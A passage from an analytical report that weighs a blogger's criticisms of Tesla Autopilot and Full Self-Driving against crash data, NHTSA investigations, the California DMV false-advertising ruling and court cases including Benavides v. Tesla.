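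By October 2026 Electrek had matched nine of these reports to fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In Moraine, Ohio, for example, news outlets had said only that "a sedan" killed a motorcyclist. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more cases. These cases support Ottenheimer's suspicion that counts based on local news are too low. But the journalists found them in Tesla's own filings, so NHTSA already knew about them.

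### Growth, the Pinto and death rates

Later posts on flyingpenguin use a chart in which Tesla's fleet grows steadily while serious incidents rise to nearly five times their starting level by 2024. Ottenheimer concluded that incidents were "accelerating faster" than Tesla was putting new cars on the road. In *Infamous Tesla Cybertruck in Cambodia is Disabled by Hitting a Curb*, a flyingpenguin page from around January 2025, he credited the data to Tesla Deaths and NHTSA.

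Ottenheimer writes that the lines separate most clearly "from 2021 onwards". NHTSA began requiring companies to report driver-assistance crashes in June 2021, so at least part of the rise comes from counting crashes that nobody had systematically counted before. It is also unclear from the caption whether the incidents are annual or cumulative. If they are cumulative, the line would curve upward as the fleet grew, even with no change in risk. For example, a fleet that grows from one to five units over five years, with one incident per unit each year, produces running totals of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15.

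More cars on the road and more driving with the system on will also produce more crashes, even at a constant rate per mile. Tesla's reported total has continued to climb, reaching nearly 4,000 crashes by October 2026. Electrek, though very critical of Tesla, accepts that the company's high mileage could explain why it has more crashes than other makers. A chart of incidents against cars cannot show whether the systems became more dangerous. Ottenheimer also misread the chart in one post, writing that the frequency of crashes had reached "5X the number of Tesla being produced", when the fivefold rise was in incidents compared with their own starting level.

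That post, flyingpenguin's *Tesla Deaths Rise in Stark Contrast*, also compares Tesla with the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. Ottenheimer wrote that the Pinto had killed about 25 people, according to Ford, when the country moved to regulate, while Tesla was "on track to kill 25 people per month".

The Pinto scandal concerned one defect, a fuel tank that could rupture and burn when another vehicle hit the car from behind. The monthly Tesla figure must count deaths in all crashes involving a Tesla, whatever the cause, because the Autopilot tally is far smaller, at 44 deaths between January 2016 and April 2024, or fewer than one every two months. A fair comparison would count either every death in a crash involving a Pinto or only the Tesla deaths caused by one defect.

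The comparison is less dramatic under the second approach, with NHTSA's 14 deaths below the Pinto's 25 and the 44 in Tesla Deaths above it. None of these counts is adjusted for the number of cars or the distance they travelled. Ottenheimer's closest parallel to the Pinto is his complaint that Tesla doors can trap people in a burning car, but he gives no total for those deaths.

He also used driver death rates from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. He listed nine models with very low rates, including the Volvo XC60 and the Subaru Ascent, and concluded that "no Tesla achieves what others can". He gave no rate for any Tesla, and a car can be missing from such a list because its rate is average or because the institute had too little data to rank it. Driver death rates also exclude pedestrians and people in other cars, and they don't distinguish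 driving on Autopilot from ordinary driving.

He then quoted the institute's suggestion that aggressive marketing helps explain the death rates of the Dodge Charger, Chevrolet Camaro and Ford Mustang, and found it strange that Tesla "isn't mentioned". The institute was discussing models with high death rates, and he doesn't show in the post that a Tesla was one of them.

### The federal record to December 2026

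NHTSA has opened a series of inquiries into Tesla's systems since its first one ended in 2017. The main ones, with their latest known status, are:

| Subject | Opened | Crashes and deaths in NHTSA's file | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking | February 2022 | None | Closed June 2026, no recall |
| Autopilot and driver engagement | June 2022 (upgrade) | 467 crashes, 14 deaths | Closed April 2024, after a recall |
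| Whether that recall worked | April 2024 | 20 crashes, no deaths | Apparently still open |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 9 crashes, 1 death | Open; upgraded March 2026 |
| Remote parking ("Summon") | January 2025 | 97 crashes, no deaths | Closed April 2026 |
| Late crash reports | August 2025 | Not applicable | Open in October 2026 |
| FSD and traffic laws | October 2025 | 14 crashes, no deaths | Apparently still open |

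On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, telling NHTSA that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The company acted under pressure from regulators, according to AP (2023). The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as updated, or nearly 99 percent.

On the day NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it opened another, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether Tesla's recall update worked, because updated cars were still crashing. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that agency testers covered the cabin camera and could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The inquiry was still open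 in October 2025, according to the news report *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' software under investigation for traffic safety violations*, and no decision has come to light since. These doubts fit Ottenheimer's view that Tesla's safeguards are too weak, but NHTSA has not announced that the recall failed.

The inquiry into crashes in poor visibility is the furthest advanced of the FSD cases. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reported that FSD had failed to recognise common conditions such as glare, or had warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company also said in 2025 that it had found a way to eliminate glare, but NHTSA did not know which cars had the fix. Gaps in Tesla's internal data may have led the company to under-report such crashes.

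In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The latest known step is a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), in which NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, the figures missing from Ottenheimer's chart. The agency also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Ottenheimer had criticised Tesla for removing radar from its cars. The title suggests that people inside the company debated the removal, but does not show what they concluded.

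The other FSD case concerns traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents and 23 injuries. Most of the incidents involved red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road, and several happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. NHTSA wants to know whether drivers had a chance to intervene, because some reports describe FSD moving into an opposing lane with little notice. Unlike in the Autopilot cases, which involved inattentive drivers, even someone watching the road might not react in time. The agency sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) in December 2025, and the two had met several times by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

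Two inquiries ended in Tesla's favour. One concerned Summon, which moves a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Electrek reported that almost all the Summon crashes caused minor damage and that none injured anyone. The other, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), began with complaints that cars were slowing sharply for no visible reason. NHTSA counted 25,900 affected vehicles but no collisions, and complaints fell to three in the first half of 2026. It closed the case on 29 June, citing "a low demonstrated hazard", but said this was not a finding that no defect existed. Some of the behaviour matched the switch from radar to cameras alone, which gives some support to Ottenheimer's criticism of that decision, though there is no evidence that the braking hurt anyone.

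In October 2026 NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). Ottenheimer's 2016 slides mentioned bad weather and school zones as part of a general warning about testing, and both are now under federal review.

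## Did Tesla and Musk mislead drivers, and what have courts and regulators decided?

Ottenheimer blames Tesla and Musk for the inflated expectations that NHTSA linked to Autopilot crashes. He argues that Musk's public statements suggest drivers hardly need to watch the road, despite the instructions to do so in Tesla's manual. He wrote in flyingpenguin's *Tesla Lied About Autopilot* that this conflict prevented buyers from giving informed consent to the risk.

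Ottenheimer calls this mix of promises and warnings "gaslighting". On this view, the contradiction is more dangerous than either message alone. Drivers would keep watching the road if they heard only the warnings, and Tesla would have to answer for its promises after a crash if it had given no warnings. Sending both lets Tesla encourage trust before a crash and point to the manual afterwards. He considers the confusion intentional, "a tactic to avoid responsibility".

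### The crash in Spring, Texas

His main example is a crash that killed two men in Spring, a suburb of Houston, on 17 April 2021. That afternoon Musk had endorsed a fan account's post saying that Autopilot came with every Tesla and looked out for drivers even when they drove manually. Shortly after 9 p.m. a Model S left a residential road, hit a tree and caught fire. Local police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat.

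Musk responded on 19 April that the logs "recovered so far" showed Autopilot had not been on, that the car did not have FSD, and that standard Autopilot needed lane lines to turn on, which the street lacked. Ottenheimer objected that Musk had promoted the product without qualification and then, within two days, listed exceptions. He wrote that Musk would have posted the exceptions first if he cared about safety.

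That complaint is partly fair. Tesla has used "Autopilot" to mean both the system that steers and a wider set of features that includes automatic emergency braking, which also works when a person is driving. So Musk's two messages could both be accurate, but an ordinary reader would struggle to tell which meaning applied.

Ottenheimer also disputed Musk's facts. He thought it "very likely to be true" that the driver's seat was empty, because witnesses had told police that the men set out to show how the car could drive itself. He suggested that the software might have mistaken something else, such as yellow light reflecting off the curve, for a lane line, and cited an owner who had filmed Autopilot engaging in an unmarked parking lot. He added that the logs might be wrong or corrupted, and police said Musk had not told them about any. He thought the car's straight path into the tree suggested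 rapid acceleration, and guessed that the men had been doing "extreme Autopilot testing".

The NTSB's evidence contradicted most of this within weeks. In its preliminary report that May, the NTSB (2021) described home-security footage of the owner getting into the driver's seat. Investigators tested a similar car on the street and found that cruise control would engage but Autosteer would not. In October the NTSB (2021) added that both front seats were occupied during the crash.

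According to Fortune's (2023) account of the final report, released that February, the driver's seat was empty because the driver had apparently moved to the back after the impact. Fortune gave his blood alcohol level as 0.151, nearly twice the usual legal limit of 0.08. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* lists the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

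The car accelerated from 39 to 67 mph just before the crash, Engadget's *NTSB* reported. Cruise control could not have done that, because it was limited to about 30 mph on that road, according to the passage of the report that Electrek quoted. The data also showed that Autopilot was never used while the man owned the car, Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters.

Ottenheimer was right about the acceleration but wrong about the empty seat and the Autopilot test, and Musk's account of the crash was correct. The logs warranted some caution because the fire had destroyed the car's main data storage and investigators relied partly on information from Tesla. But the investigators' road tests and the car's separate crash recorder supported the same conclusion. Ottenheimer updated his post only once, five days after the crash, so it still presents the theory the NTSB rejected.

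One criticism in that update is still valid. Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports said that in its test, Autopilot "couldn't even tell if there was a driver there at all". This was a real weakness, even though nobody exploited it in the Spring crash. The complaint about mixed messages is also valid, because it is based on what Musk posted. But the crash is not evidence that those messages hurt anyone, since the driver was drunk, speeding and not using Autopilot.

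### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it warned that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to think the system was more capable than it was and to trust it too much. It noted that other manufacturers used more modest words, such as "assist". NHTSA did not order Tesla to change the name.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, went further and accused Tesla of false advertising in November 2023. The case covered the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and a sentence on Tesla's website describing a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and unlawful. According to the judge, "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful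 tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

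Tesla avoided the suspension. By 17 February 2026, it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Carscoops (2026) reported that Tesla had also discontinued the feature itself in the United States and Canada.

Four days earlier, however, Tesla had sued to overturn the decision. Tesla says the department "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser and never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The suit asks a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. The case was apparently still undecided in December 2026.

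The California decision is the strongest official support for Ottenheimer's charge of deception, particularly because the judge used the word "intentionally". But it concerns advertising and does not establish that the names caused any crash.

Tesla has done better against investors and buyers. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected investors' claims about Musk's safety statements. The judges read Musk as saying that "a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). That reading does not fit a 2016 recording that Ottenheimer quotes from trial testimony, in which Musk said that two Tesla models "can drive autonomously with greater safety than a person".

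Tesla's lawyers called some of Musk's safety claims "mere puffing" that no reasonable investor would rely on. Ottenheimer takes this as an admission that the claims were false. In law, puffery is a boast too vague to rely on, so calling a claim puffery doesn't mean admitting it was false. But that defence is hard to reconcile with Tesla wanting drivers to believe its safety message.

In October 2026 the same appeals court ruled that buyers of "Full Self-Driving" could not sue as a class (Ehsan, 2026, *Tesla Just Won in Court*). The judges found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling leaves open whether the statement was false.

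### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest verdict against Tesla over Autopilot came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on along a two-lane rural road. The system limited the car to 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

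Most of the facts were undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard warned McGee that cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no alert and did not brake. Autopilot displayed a visual alert and switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact.

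In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

Much of the trial concerned the car's data. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing video and sensor records, then deleted its own copy, according to Electrek's review of the trial transcripts, which Ottenheimer quotes. According to the review, it also took years to make Tesla acknowledge the file. The plaintiffs' experts eventually recovered data from the car's computer showing that the upload had happened. One expert testified that Tesla had supplied blurred video and turned text files into unsearchable images.

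Ottenheimer calls this concealment and compares it to the document shredding in the Enron scandal. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said the judge had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found no prejudice to the plaintiffs. The record supports a serious complaint about how Tesla handled the data, but not the comparison with Enron.

The most important ruling on deception came before the trial, when Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported. There was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's statements or seen the Tesla video saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". He did not think Musk had influenced his purchase, though he had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas hands-free. The case went to the jury on the claims of defective design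 and failure to warn.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million against Tesla. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

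The jury could award punitive damages for either intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Gross negligence required only "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's safety, according to the jury instructions published by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The verdict therefore means the jury found at least gross negligence, but it does not establish that Tesla lied or knew its conduct was wrong.

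Juries had previously sided with Tesla in two California trials over Autopilot, both in 2023. One was in Los Angeles over a driver's injuries, and the other was in Riverside County over a driver's death. In 2025 a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, the case over the 2019 crash at Delray Beach. The plaintiffs had accused Tesla of selling a system it knew was unsafe, but the judges noted evidence that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards.

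Ottenheimer's post about the testimony goes much further than the Benavides verdict. He accuses Tesla of lying and of violating a century of engineering ethics, citing professional codes from 1912 to 1914 and the rule that engineers must "hold paramount" public safety. That rule is a reasonable standard for judging a company that let a driver continue after 23 strikeouts. His historical claim is weaker, since early codes tended to put loyalty to the employer first and the "paramount" wording became standard only decades later. The codes also bind individual engineers, and Ottenheimer does not identify any whose advice Tesla overruled.

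Ottenheimer often presents the views of the plaintiffs' experts as if the court had adopted them. He also cites "court findings" of "reasonable evidence" that Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. The phrase appears to come from a 2023 ruling in the Banner case that the Florida appeals court reversed.

Ottenheimer's best technical point is that the car detected the danger and did nothing. One expert testified that it had correctly identified a pedestrian 140 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers that distance in about 1.5 seconds, so an alert would hardly have helped the driver, who was looking at the floor. Immediate hard braking might have helped, since a Tesla that can stop from 60 mph in 108 feet, as in the test Ottenheimer cited in 2016, needs about 115 feet from 62 mph. But Tesla said no car sold in 2019 could brake automatically for a vehicle parked outside its lane, and one of the plaintiffs'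 own experts had not concluded that automatic braking should have triggered.

Tesla's main reply is that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, looking down and pressing the accelerator, and the company argues that no other car "would have stopped when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" McGee accepted much of this. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking," and later testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. Tesla also objected to the jury hearing Musk's statements, which it described as predictions about future cars, but in the 2016 recording Musk was talking about cars already on sale.

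McGee's use of the accelerator is a weaker defence for Tesla than it sounds, because he never pressed it more than 20 percent of the way down and Autopilot kept steering. Tesla had designed the system to keep steering while the driver overrode its speed control, which made it easier for McGee to take his eyes off the road. By contrast, a driver who crashed into a Texas house in 2026, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the pedal all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

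In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, filed a brief arguing that Florida does not allow punitive damages when a manufacturer has met industry standards or when someone else is mostly to blame.

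Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tesla wants punitive damages no larger than the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

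### Does deception excuse the driver?

Ottenheimer's answer is clearest in flyingpenguin's *AU Tesla Owner Jailed After She Claimed Her Autopilot Hit Pedestrian*. An Australian driver who hit a pedestrian blamed Autopilot for two years. According to the news report he quotes, analysis showed that she had not slowed down, and police found that Autopilot was not on 30 seconds before the crash. Ottenheimer sees her as the victim of an "advanced fee fraud", in which people pay for a capability that never arrives. He argues that the court jailed someone Tesla had deceived and left the company unpunished.

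The quoted evidence does not support that reading. Ottenheimer suggests that Autopilot had switched off "without sufficient warning", but that is not in the news report. He also treats her failure to brake as a sign that she trusted the car, but it is equally consistent with ordinary inattention. She may have believed Autopilot was on, or she may have been looking for an excuse. Ottenheimer counts her among the "liars" in the case, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that she was duped.

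Deception reduces a driver's blame only if the driver believed the false claim, had some reason to believe it, and relied on it when it mattered. In March 2025, a California judge let a jury consider whether a driver had relied on exaggerated claims by Tesla and Musk, according to Singleton Schreiber's *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, an account by a plaintiffs' law firm. The case concerned a 15-year-old killed when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his family's pickup.

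McGee only partly meets the test. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, but testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. His strikeouts count against him because he had received repeated warnings to pay attention. They also count against Tesla because it kept letting him use the system again.

A company's deception also does not cancel a driver's duty to other people on the road. Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to Tesla's experiment or to McGee's inattention. A criminal court trying a driver decides whether the driver committed the offence, while a civil jury can divide fault between the driver and the manufacturer. Jailing a driver therefore does not clear the manufacturer, although Ottenheimer assumes it does. In 2016 he reportedly considered Joshua Brown "just as culpable" as Tesla, and the Benavides jury assigned the driver about twice as much fault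 as the company.
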